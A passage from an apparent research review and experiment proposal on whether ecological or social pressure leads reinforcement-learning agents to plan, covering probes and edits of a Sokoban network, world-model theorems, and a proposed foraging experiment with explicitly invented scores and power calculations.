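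In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues measured the gap between reading information and using it. They counted how often an edit made the agent act as intended, and also reported a best-case rate, which counts an edit as a success if it can produce any one of the alternative moves.

| What the probe reads | F1 score (out of 100) | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
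| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but editing with it hardly changed anything. Wagner and colleagues' blinding test on digital prey followed the same principle, since it measured what the prey lost without the information.

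A failed edit doesn't prove that the agent ignores the information, because the probe may have learned to read it from the wrong place. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's channels one by one. The network stores 32 numbers for each square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. They found that many channels directly represent movement in one direction. Editing the channels for the agent's movement worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits based on the earlier probe. The probe had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

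The most successful edits, at 99.7 per cent, were to channels that represent only the immediate next action, which requires no foresight. Edit success alone therefore doesn't show that an agent plans, and experimenters also need to consider what the edited channels represent.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search, because they found no sign that it assigned values to competing plans and picked the best. The 2025 study describes how it chooses instead. The network first marks squares next to boxes and targets. Its weights then extend each route by a square or so at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, going straight where possible and turning otherwise. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box,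 each suppresses the other, and the one with stronger activity wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by damaging the network. Erasing the memory held in the 59 channels that store routes lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased a random 37 of the route channels, which still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections through which routes suppress each other left both routes active. The main analysis covers one trained network, but they found the same kinds of connections in four others trained from different random seeds.

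This fits the definition of a learned planner used here, although the evaluation is crude. The network prefers short routes mainly because they connect a box to a target sooner, and it does not appear to estimate how many points each route will earn. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about a replication of Guez and colleagues' network, suggested that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and Taufeeque and colleagues later argued the same. They treat the strength of activity along a route as a learned measure of value, which differs from the training reward because it ignores the penalty for each step. The network clearly forms alternatives and selects among them, but it is debatable whether this measure counts as an explicitly represented objective, which Hubinger and colleagues require.

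The planner developed in Sokoban, which contains no other agents, so social pressure isn't necessary for planning to develop. The training included 900,000 levels and many irreversible mistakes, either of which might have favoured planning. Nobody has trained the same network on ten levels, or on a version of the game that allows pulling, and then repeated the internal tests.

### What competence implies about world models

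Researchers can also infer what an agent knows from its choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its world. This model is a good approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The proof uses an agent's choices to estimate a probability. Suppose a robot on an icy floor succeeds 70 per cent of the time when it tries to step north from a certain square. An experimenter who doesn't know this number offers the robot two ways to achieve its goal. It can press the left button and then succeed in at most k of 100 attempts at the step, or press the right button and then succeed in more than k. A robot that always picks the more likely option will press the right button for every k up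 to 69 and the left button from 70 onwards. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability is about 70 per cent, and only needs to see which button the robot presses, without watching it walk on the ice or looking inside it.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. The agent must achieve every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If δ is 0.1, it must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time where a perfect agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For goals with up to n steps in sequence, the error in the recovered probability is at most

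√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The robot's goal has 201 steps, one for the button and two for each attempt (making the attempt and getting the required result). With P at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.05. With five attempts, or 11 steps, it could be as large as 0.22. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a model.

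The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. Sokoban breaks the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, because a box in a corner can never come out. Richens and colleagues tested a weaker requirement in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The world models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

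Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The result now holds for agents that can't see the full state, and for agents that act at random, provided δ is below one half. Above that limit, an agent could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin and still do well enough without knowing anything.

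He also proved that much simpler choices are enough for an agent that doesn't act at random. The robot could choose between r successes in a row, which has probability pʳ, and s failures in a row, which has probability (1 − p)ˢ. If it prefers three successes to one failure, and one failure to four successes, then p must lie between about 0.68 and 0.72.

The extension to hidden information is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and carry no penalty for taking a long time. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and after pressing the button it can do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail with a time penalty, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can see.

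An agent can have a world model without using it to search. A programmer could work out the best action for every goal and situation in a small world and store the answers in a table. An agent that looks up its actions in this table would meet the theorem's conditions, and its choices would reveal an accurate world model, but it would never consider a future action. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses its model to plan.

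They also suggest that their result could make special explanations such as uncertainty about resources or social complexity unnecessary, since even simple navigation goals in a world with one agent require a world model. But the theorem only describes what a capable agent must contain. Ecological and social pressure could still differ in how often they produce capable agents. Comparing the two pressures with this method would require agents that accept many different goals as inputs, and most of the agents in the experiments described so far have one fixed reward.

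### Controls for the internal tests

A probe on the raw board measures how much of the answer is already in the input. But Bush and colleagues' smallest raw probe received only one square, while the network's activity at that square also reflects the squares around it. When they gave the raw probe a 3 × 3 patch, its score for box moves rose from 0.25 to 0.52. The score of the probe on the network's second-layer activity barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.95, so a large gap remained. A stricter control would train a small separate network on the whole board to predict the agent's moves.

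Even with random weights, a network mixes information from neighbouring squares and may make some of it easier to read. Probing an untrained network with the same structure controls for this effect. However, an untrained agent behaves differently, which changes the labels that the probe has to predict. The experimenter can avoid this by showing both networks recordings of the trained agent's episodes and training both sets of probes to predict what the trained agent did next. Bush and colleagues ran a related test, probing their agent at 50 points early in training. The probe scores rose at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from thinking steps.

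Network capacity should be the same in every condition, with equal numbers of layers, weights and updates per move. Bush and colleagues compared a DRC that used one layer nine times per move with one that used nine layers once each. After the same amount of training, the one-layer network solved 84.9 per cent of unseen levels and the nine-layer network solved 94.2 per cent. Five thinking steps let the one-layer network solve 0.8 per cent more medium-difficulty levels and the nine-layer network 5.3 per cent more. If one had trained alone and the other with rivals, these differences could look like an effect of social pressure. Where network size evolves, the experimenter can take the final sizes from each condition and train networks of every size under both pressures.

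The probes also need the same number of weights and training examples in each condition. Results also depend on the layer. In the nine-layer agent, probes decoded box routes slightly better from the eighth layer than from the sixth, but edits worked much better in the sixth. An experimenter should choose the layer using one set of levels and report results on another. Five probes trained on the same agent count as one replicate.

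### When a plan depends on other agents

When other agents are present, a good plan must include predictions of their moves. Suppose a forager is equally far from an east patch and a west patch, and a rival will empty whichever one it visits first. The forager's best route depends on where the rival will go. A good test uses two rivals of different colours that start from the same place, one always going east and the other always going west. The starting place should stay the same because an agent with only a reflex to keep away from others could respond correctly when the rival is moved. A forager that plans should head for the other patch before the rival moves. A forager that had only learned to link each colour to a direction could do the same, so the test should include new layouts in which the best first move against the same rival is different.

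The internal test then needs two probes, one for the forager's own planned route and one for the route it predicts the rival will take. If changing the predicted route from east to west switches the forager's plan from west to east, and the forager then goes east, the forager is using the prediction to plan. If its plan stays the same, the network may hold the prediction without using it, or the probe may have read the prediction from the wrong part of the network.

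Thinking steps also need adjusting. If the rival keeps moving while the forager stands still, the forager gains time to think but loses food. Pausing every agent avoids this, but a forager with memory might mistake a paused rival for one that has chosen to wait. Occasional pauses during training would teach it to ignore them.

Plans may also be harder to read in a world with other agents. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on a version of Pac-Man in which ghosts chase the player by a fixed search rule. They found little sign of the label that had worked for the agent's moves in Sokoban. Probes scored higher when the label covered only the next 16 steps, but their scores were still relatively low. The network often changed large parts of its plan and seemed to aim for the next useful object instead of planning to the end of the episode. Bush and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary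 and did not probe for the ghosts' moves.

A low score in a social world need not mean less planning. If the rival tosses a coin between the patches and the forager takes the other one, even a perfect reading of the forager's plan can't always predict where it will end up. The experimenter can measure this limit by saving a moment in an episode and rerunning it many times with different random choices by the rival. How often the forager makes its most common choice, averaged over many such moments, is the best score that any probe could be expected to reach. The probe's score can then be expressed as a share of the possible improvement:

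(probe − raw-board control) / (limit − raw-board control)

For example, probes might predict which of four patches the agent will visit next:

| | Raw-board control | Probe | Limit | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40% | 88% | 100% | 0.8 |
| With rivals | 40% | 64% | 70% | 0.8 |

The probe scores differ by 24 percentage points between the two worlds, but the probes recover the same share of the predictable information in both. This share becomes unreliable when the limit is close to the control, so the experimenter should exclude such worlds. The probes should also predict the same labels the same number of steps ahead in both conditions, and the experimenter should compare the effect of edits with that of random edits in each condition.

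It also helps to test every agent in both worlds, with all other agents frozen. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from the test levels instead of the training. An agent that has never been alone may do badly in an empty world just because that world is unfamiliar, so each group should spend a small, equal share of its training in the other group's world.

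## A worked experiment that crosses both pressures

The experiment proposed here would vary both ecological and social pressure, compare frozen, replayed and live companions, and then look for planning inside the trained agents. No study described so far did all three. The experiment has not been run, and its scores are invented. It uses the 20 × 20 foraging grid described earlier, with the 11 × 11 window, and rewards each agent for what it eats.

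### Nine conditions

Ecological pressure has two levels. At the low level, each learner trains on ten maps whose food patches never move. At the high level, it trains on 10,000 maps, and the patches move every 50 steps through a fixed cycle of four sites. Because the levels differ in both the number of maps and the movement of the patches, the experiment can't show which of the two caused a difference. Testing them separately would double the number of conditions, so that can wait until the experiment finds an effect.

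At each level, learners train in one of four social arms:

| Social arm | What the learner meets |
|---|---|
| None | No other agents |
| Frozen | Three companions, drawn for each episode from a fixed pool |
| Replayed | The same companions, in the order in which an earlier run produced them |
| Live | Three companions that learn alongside it |

The live runs supply the companions for the frozen and replayed runs. Each of the three live companions has its own network, and the software saves all three networks after every update. If 1,024 copies of the world run in parallel and the networks update every 128 steps, 40 million steps of training contain only about 300 updates, so storage is not a problem. A replayed learner starts from a new random seed and meets the saved trios in order. A frozen learner meets a trio picked at random from the same set in each episode. Frozen and replayed learners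 therefore meet the same companions about equally often, and only the order differs. Zaman and colleagues instead took their frozen parasites from the midpoint of a run.

Each live run supplies companions for one frozen run and one replayed run. If every replayed learner faced the same recording, the result might depend on a quirk of that recording, no matter how many learners there were.

The experimenter can test the replay software by giving a recording to a learner with the same seed as the original learner. The new run should match the original exactly. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, repeated six training runs on a laptop processor and got identical weights each time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that exact repetition is often impractical on graphics processors (GPUs), so a short run on an ordinary processor may be best for this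 test.

The software has to replay the companions' policies, not their recorded moves. Companions that repeated recorded moves would not react when the learner took their food, so the replayed arm would remove their ability to react as well as their ability to adapt.

The learner must also choose its own actions. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on identical data, but only one agent in each pair chose the actions that produced it. They based this on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input and only the one that controlled the movement learned to see properly. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for its partner. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning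 in Model-based RL*, found a similar problem on 31 tasks with agents that learn a model of their world. A learner trained on a recording of someone else's experience would therefore probably do badly whatever its companions were like.

Live companions might help only because they keep the problem at the right difficulty. The ninth condition tests this by replacing them with an adaptive level generator, which also adjusts difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes such generators as inducing an autocurriculum, the term Leibo and colleagues used for groups of learners. The generator chooses among the changing maps by the p(1 − p) rule, where p is the learner's chance of gathering at least half as much food as a hand-written forager. The comparison group is solitary learners that get changing maps at random.

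A poor generator would make adaptive maps look useless. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and the problem gets worse in larger environments. The p(1 − p) rule avoids estimating regret, but the experimenter should still check that the learner succeeds on about half of the chosen maps.

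### The same tests for every agent

After training, the experimenter freezes each learner's weights and tests it alone and with companions, on new maps where the patches either stay still or move. The companions come from separate training runs, so the learner has never met them. The food score is the amount a learner gathers as a percentage of what a hand-written forager that sees the whole map gathers in the same world. Solitary and social tests count equally towards this score. The planning score measures how often editing a later step of the learner's plan changes its first action, compared with random edits.

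Every learner spends 5 per cent of its training alone and 5 per cent with hand-written companions, so that both kinds of test are familiar. These shares must be small because larger ones could hide a weakness of training with live companions. In Singh's experiment, replacing the usual opponent with a random player in 20 per cent of episodes prevented a collapse.

The planning score should be a number rather than a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent is a planner. Reveron-Fonseca recorded whether each of 30 agents had "acquired" its task, based on two consecutive test scores above a threshold. Retesting the same saved networks changed the verdict for eight of them. Detecting a 10-point difference between two kinds of agent would take 93 pairs of runs with this yes-or-no measure but only 11 with the final success rate. Reveron-Fonseca also kept 64 test maps sealed until the analysis plan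 was final, which prevents an experimenter from choosing the analysis that gives the best-looking result.

### Four contrasts, with invented scores

Suppose that the experiment produces these average food scores from 50 runs per cell, and that the standard deviation between runs in a cell is 10 points:

| Invented food scores | None | Frozen | Replayed | Live | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
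| Few fixed maps | 40 | 44 | 45 | 46 | – |
| Many changing maps | 55 | 63 | 67 | 79 | 68 |

Subtracting each social arm from the next gives the effects of facing others, of change over time, and of reciprocity, where the companions also adapt to the learner. The fourth contrast is the interaction, which is an effect's size on changing maps minus its size on fixed maps.

| Contrast | Fixed maps | Changing maps | Average | Interaction |
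|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen − none (facing others) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Replayed − frozen (change over time) | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Live − replayed (reciprocity) | 1 | 12 | 6.5 | 11 |
| Margin of error (95%) | ±3.9 | ±3.9 | ±2.8 | ±5.5 |

The three effects add up to the difference between live companions and none, which is 6 points on fixed maps and 24 on changing maps. Neighbouring contrasts share an arm, so if the frozen runs score 2 points too high by chance, the first contrast rises by 2 and the second falls by 2.

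In these invented results, the effect of reciprocity clearly depends on the ecology. Reciprocity adds 12 points on changing maps and 1 on fixed maps, so the average of 6.5 describes neither. The results don't show that the effect of change over time also depends on the ecology. That effect is 4 points on changing maps and 1 on fixed maps, so the interaction is only 3 points, with a margin of 5.5. The 4-point effect is just large enough to be statistically significant and the 1-point effect isn't, but it would be a mistake to infer an interaction from that. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests this mistake as one reason why so many studies appear to find interactions.

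Learners score 13 points more with the generator than with random maps. The fairest comparison is with the 16-point gain from live over frozen companions, because the generator and the live companions both change over time and adapt to the learner. The two gains differ by 3 points, well within the margin of 5.5. These results would therefore be no evidence that adaptation by other agents helps more than adaptation by the maps. To separate change from adaptation in the generator condition as well, the experimenter could replay each generator's sequence of maps to a new learner.

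*How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (Schad, Vasishth and colleagues, 2018) recommends testing planned contrasts instead of starting with an overall test, which can show that some groups differ but not which ones. It calls comparisons between neighbouring levels of a factor "repeated contrasts". The eight cells of the main design allow seven independent comparisons: one between the ecologies, three between neighbouring social arms, and three interactions.

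Earlier results give some reason to expect an interaction. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) used the game Overcooked to compare agents trained in many kitchens, without specially varied partners, to agents trained in one kitchen with varied partners. The agents from many kitchens cooperated better with unfamiliar partners, even in kitchens where they had not trained. Agents trained with varied partners by two other methods scored zero in all 100 new kitchens. McKee and colleagues did not test whether training with varied partners prepares an agent for new levels, but in this study it did not prepare agents for new kitchens.

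### What has to match

Apart from the two pressures, the learners' training should be as similar as possible:

| What to match | How |
|---|---|
| Training steps | 40 million for every learner |
| Data | The learner learns only from what it experiences itself, never from its companions' experience |
| Computing per learner | The same number of updates, and the same processing before each move |
| Network size | The same structure and memory everywhere, with inputs for other agents that stay at zero when there are none |
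| Maps | The first run in every social arm uses the same maps, the second run another shared set, and so on |
| Learning rate | The same number of trial settings per condition, with seeds that the main experiment doesn't use |
| Reward | Food eaten, divided by the typical spread of total reward in that condition |

McKee and colleagues matched maps in this way so that a lucky set of maps could not make one population size look better than another. The reward needs rescaling because many learning algorithms add a small fixed bonus for trying varied actions. If companions halve a learner's food, the bonus doubles relative to the food reward.

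A live run trains four networks instead of one, so it necessarily uses more total computing than a solitary run. The extra computing doesn't give the learner an advantage, and it may add little time. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of multi-agent games that run on GPUs, became only modestly slower with more agents, and the main effect was an increase in memory use.

What agents observe needs particular care because a treatment can accidentally give them useful information. Reveron-Fonseca trained agents to pick up a red ball on a 7 × 7 grid within 32 steps. A network with memory succeeded in 84 per cent of tests and a smaller one without memory in 59 per cent. The reward shrank with every step, and only the network with memory could keep track of time, so the difference is not clear evidence that remembering the map helps.

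In a second experiment with longer training, the network with memory succeeded in 95.0 per cent of tests on new maps. A network of the same size without memory succeeded in 65.1 per cent of tests, and in 91.7 per cent when it received the step number as an input. Most of the apparent benefit of memory therefore came from keeping track of time. Companions on the foraging grid could also indicate the time, for example if they all set off for the next site just before the food moves, so every learner should receive the step number.

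### Matching the strength of the treatments

Companions eat food, so solitary learners would have more without an adjustment. If the companions in a pilot study eat 150 items per episode, the software can remove 150 items at random times and places from each solitary world. The difference between learners with frozen companions and learners with none then reflects how the companions behave rather than how much food they leave.

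The ecological and social treatments should also be about equally hard on an agent that has not adapted to either. The experimenter can measure this with a reference agent, whose policy never changes:

strength = 1 − (return with the treatment / return without it)

Suppose that a reference agent gathers 100 items alone on fixed maps, 70 alone on changing maps and 85 with companions on fixed maps, so the ecological treatment has a strength of 0.30 and the social treatment 0.15. If the ecological treatment had the larger effect on learning, this might be only because it was twice as strong. To match the strengths, the experimenter could make the patches move less often until the reference agent gathers about 85 items alone on changing maps too. A similar measurement might have shown in advance that the barriers in Wagner and colleagues' experiment were too mild.

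The three arms with companions need no such adjustment. Their learners meet the same saved companions for the same share of training, so the average strength for a fixed reference agent is the same in all three. In Zaman and colleagues' experiment, the starting numbers of parasites differed.

The social treatment may still be stronger in one ecology than in the other. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (2023) explains that agents interact more intensely on some maps of a game than on others, and that the benefit of training with varied companions differs accordingly. If companions reduce the reference agent's food intake by 15 per cent on fixed maps and 30 per cent on changing maps, an interaction between the two pressures might simply reflect the stronger social treatment on changing maps. The experimenter should therefore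 measure the treatment's strength in both ecologies and, if it differs much, adjust the number of companions or the spacing of the patches.

The choice of reference agent also affects the result. An agent that has always foraged alone may be helpless among companions, which would make the social treatment look stronger than it is. It is safer to use several reference agents, such as a hand-written forager, an agent trained alone and an agent trained in a group, and to report the treatment's strength for each.

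Two pressures can reduce an agent's return equally without giving it the same opportunity to benefit from intelligence. For example, random failures in the agent's moves would reduce its return, but no amount of planning could prevent them. The experimenter can check for this by comparing how much food a simple forager and a very good one gather in each world. If the good one gathers hardly any more, the treatment makes life harder without rewarding better behaviour.

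### How many runs

For 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, the number of runs needed in each cell is about

n = k(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Power is the chance of detecting a real effect, and d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. k reflects how much random variation enters the comparison. It is 2 for a difference between two cells and 4 for a difference of differences, which uses four cells. It is 1 for a contrast averaged over both ecologies, because averaging cancels some of the variation.

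| Comparison | k | Runs per cell to detect 0.8 standard deviations | Smallest effect detectable with 50 runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over both ecologies | 1 | 13 | 0.40 |
| Difference between two cells | 2 | 25 | 0.56 |
| Interaction | 4 | 49 | 0.79 |

An experiment with 25 runs per cell would have only about a 51 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of 0.8 standard deviations, according to Data Colada's calculation for the same kind of case. With 50 runs per cell, the chance rises to about 80 per cent.

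Zaman and colleagues' results suggest that 0.8 standard deviations is a reasonable effect size to plan for. Hosts with live parasites were more complex than hosts with replayed ones in about 77 per cent of pairs. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, this would correspond to a difference of about 1 standard deviation. Hosts with frozen parasites were more complex than hosts with none in 68 per cent of pairs, which would correspond to about 0.66 standard deviations and take 36 runs per cell to detect.

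*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out that an interaction is often smaller than the effect it modifies, and that its size depends on whether the effect disappears, reverses or only shrinks under the other condition. If reciprocity adds 0.8 standard deviations on changing maps and nothing on fixed maps, the interaction is 0.8 and detecting it takes 49 runs per cell. If reciprocity helps on changing maps and does equal harm on fixed maps, the interaction is 1.6 and detecting it takes only 13. If the effect is 70 per cent smaller on fixed maps, the interaction is 0.56 and detecting it takes about 100.

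*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average effect. An interaction needs four times as many runs as an average effect of the same size, and halving its size quadruples that number again. For an average effect of 0.8, this means about 196 runs per cell. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that even simple comparisons between language models trained by reinforcement learning can need many runs. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per group, and a 2-point gain takes 99.

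Testing several interactions also reduces power. Under Holm's correction for three tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05. With 50 runs per cell, an interaction of 0.8 standard deviations would pass the strictest threshold only about 67 per cent of the time. The experimenter should therefore choose one main interaction beforehand. Reciprocity is the best choice here because it is the only contrast that requires live companions.

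The experiment needs a pilot study to estimate the standard deviation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests about ten runs, but Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend at least 20. In one of their examples, a pilot of five runs that underestimated the standard deviation by 40 per cent would lead an experimenter to plan 7 runs per group instead of 17. They also compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm and got a p-value of 0.031, which would normally count as evidence of a difference. Matching maps and companions across arms may reduce random variation, and the pilot would show by how much.

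The experiment has 450 runs, 50 in each of the eight cells and 50 for the generator. At an assumed 1,000 seconds per run, they take 125 hours of computing. With 20 runs per condition, the pilot would add 180 runs, or 50 hours. The assumed speed seems realistic. *Assistax* (2025), a simulator for assistive robots, takes about 20 minutes to train several agents for 40 million steps on a GPU, while an equivalent run in an older simulator takes about 8.3 hours. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) trains and deploys policies for robot teams in 10 minutes.

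Forty million steps may be too few for planning to develop, since Bush and colleagues trained their Sokoban agent for 250 million. At the same speed, 450 runs of that length would take about 780 hours, or a month on one machine. The experimenter should use the pilot to check that at least some agents develop signs of planning in the time allowed. If none do, the planning score cannot differ between conditions.

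### What the possible results would mean

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Frozen companions help, and replayed and live ones add nothing | Facing varied companions is enough, and they don't need to change |
| Replayed companions help more than frozen ones, and live ones add nothing | The order of the companions matters, so a schedule fixed in advance could replace live learning |
| Live companions help more than replayed ones, but the generator is no better than random maps | Adaptation by other agents matters, and adaptive maps are no substitute |
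| The generator helps about as much as live companions do compared with frozen ones | A problem that adapts to the learner helps, whether or not it involves other agents |
| Live companions help less than replayed ones | Co-adaptation makes the learner's skills narrower, as in Singh's experiment |
| Companions help more on changing maps than on fixed ones | The two pressures reinforce each other |
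| Companions help only on fixed maps | Companions supply variety that the maps lack, so one pressure can replace the other |
| Companions raise scores only in the social tests | The learner gains social skills that don't help it forage alone |
| The food score rises but the planning score doesn't | The pressure produces better foragers, with no sign that it favours planners |
| All effects are close to zero, with small margins of error | Any effects in this world are too small to matter |
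| No effect is significant, but the margins are wide | The experiment is inconclusive |

More than one row can apply. For example, the invented scores fit both the row about the generator and the row about pressures that reinforce each other.

To interpret a null result, the experimenter needs to decide beforehand which effects would be too small to matter. With 50 runs per cell, the margin of error is about 0.39 standard deviations for a difference between two cells and 0.55 for an interaction. An observed difference of zero would therefore rule out differences larger than 0.39, but an observed interaction of zero would still be consistent with a moderate interaction.

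A threshold also prevents the opposite mistake of making too much of a small effect. Reveron-Fonseca had decided to count the prediction as supported only if the network with memory beat the memoryless network with a clock by at least 15 percentage points. The gap was 3.3 points, so Reveron-Fonseca counted the prediction as unsupported, even though the gap was statistically significant after correction (p = 0.041).

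### Warning signs

Live companions can stop providing a changing challenge. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in Kuhn Poker, in which one player was forced to check and then fold in every hand. Against a fixed opponent that had learned an equilibrium strategy before this restriction, the player lost an average of 0.228 points per hand. Against an opponent that kept learning, it lost 0.926, close to the maximum of 1, because the opponent learned to bet every time. The paper attributes the gap to co-adaptation, but the experiment had no replay arm, so its results can't separate the effect of reciprocity from that of change over time. After the collapse, the results hardly varied, which suggests that the live opponent had in effect stopped changing.

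The experimenter can detect a collapse by testing the reference agent against each set of saved companions. If the agent's food loss drops towards zero, the companions have become harmless. If the companions' behaviour stops changing from one save to the next, the live arm has lost the feature it was meant to test. The main analysis should still include these runs, since they may contain the most successful learners.

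Scores near the ceiling can hide real effects or create false interactions. If every arm scores 97 on fixed maps, companions will appear to help only on changing maps, even if they taught useful skills on both. The pilot should therefore include test worlds hard enough to leave room for improvement. Even below the ceiling, the choice of scale matters when the score is a success rate. Suppose companions raise success from 50 to 60 per cent on changing maps and from 90 to 94 per cent on fixed maps. The effect is larger on changing maps in percentage points, but larger on fixed maps in odds, which rise by a factor of 1.74 there and 1.5 on changing maps. An interaction that reverses with the scale is weak evidence that the two pressures affect each other.

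Probes that work on untrained networks are another warning sign. Reveron-Fonseca trained a probe to read the step number from the network with memory. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the probe scored 0.84 on the trained network and 0.52 on the same network before training, because the contents of a memory drift as inputs accumulate. The probe failed on the raw observation, so with only that control, the whole 0.84 would have seemed to come from training. Moving companions might make the drift in an untrained network's memory more informative, so the experimenter needs a separate untrained baseline for each test world.

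## Which experiments to run first

The grid experiment would separate the effects of different companions more cleanly than any study so far, but nobody knows whether agents on that grid learn to plan. Four other experiments would compete with it for time and computing. One adds a second agent to Sokoban, where tests for planning already exist. Another removes a pressure midway through training to see whether planning persists. A third adds replayed opponents to the game training of language models. The last evolves networks under both pressures at once, with a penalty for neurons. The table lists all five in the suggested order.

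| Experiment | Cost | Causal inference | Closeness to planning | What a null result would teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban with a second agent | About 15 billion steps | Clear, if skill is matched | Very close | A second agent adds little to planning in a world where the tests for planning work |
| Foraging grid | 18 billion steps with smaller networks | Clearest | Unknown before the pilot | Little about planning, unless some agents plan |
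| Removing a pressure midway | Low, once planners exist | Clear, with an unchanged control | Very close | Planning outlasts the pressure that produced it |
| Replayed opponents for language models | About 9,600 GPU-hours | Clear for the added training only | Distant | Opponents need not adapt to this model |
| Evolving networks with neuron costs | Up to 6 billion steps per run, with tiny networks | Depends on the energy cost chosen | Distant, since it measures size | Little, unless it holds at several energy costs |

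### A second agent in Sokoban

Sokoban should come first because networks are already known to plan in it. Probes and edits can detect the plan, so a null result would be hard to blame on a faulty test. Bush and colleagues also list the role of training factors, such as the environment's dynamics, as a question for future work.

Networks that train alone on 900,000 levels already plan, so adding a second agent could hardly make them start. The experimenter needs a version of the game in which some networks learn to plan and others don't. They could find one by training solitary networks on 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 900,000 levels, which would also test Hubinger and colleagues' argument about diversity. The runs can be fairly short. Bush and colleagues found that the plan representations largely formed within the first 50 million of 250 million steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues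 (2024) found that most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within 70 million. Ten runs of 70 million steps for each number of levels would take 4.2 billion steps, about twice as many as Taufeeque and colleagues used to train one network.

The experimenter would then add the second agent and test two different numbers of levels, both near the point where planning starts to appear. Running the grid experiment's four social arms, with 20 replicates of each combination, would take another 11.2 billion steps.

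The learner must also have a reason to predict the second agent. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained networks with memory to play Overcooked with frozen partners. The partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup, and the learner could choose which job its partner did. Probes could decode the partner's speed at each job from the learner's memory, and they became more accurate as the episode went on. They were less accurate for learners trained with a single partner. They were also significantly less accurate for learners trained with all the partners but unable to influence them, so training with varied partners was not enough by itself.

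Assigning a partner's job is a cruder kind of influence than interacting with a rival. But the result suggests that a second Sokoban agent would be a weak treatment if it ignored the learner. The second agent could instead respond to the learner, for example by pushing whichever box the learner leaves alone.

Differences in skill could also distort the comparison. *Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in earlier box-pushing studies, single-agent learning was more efficient and consistent than multi-agent learning in complex environments. A network with a companion might therefore plan less only because it has learned less. Comparing networks at equal solve rates, as well as after equal training, would help detect this.

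Some levels may be impossible for two agents. The search program in *Solving Multi-Agent Sokoban via LaCAM* (2026) can solve levels with more than 100 agents or more than 100 boxes, so it could confirm that many two-agent levels have a solution. But its designers focused on coordination rather than very hard puzzles, and it may fail on a level that has a solution.

Researchers can automate some of the work of testing 160 networks for planning. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues automatically labelled the channels of four further networks by how well each channel predicted future moves. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Du and Chung gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it planned. On average, the agents rediscovered 8.33 of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' paper, although they may have seen that paper in training. They were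 better at probing the network than at editing it to change its behaviour, and editing is the more important test here. It would therefore be safest for researchers to design the edits themselves and run the same script on every network.

### The grid, and removing a pressure

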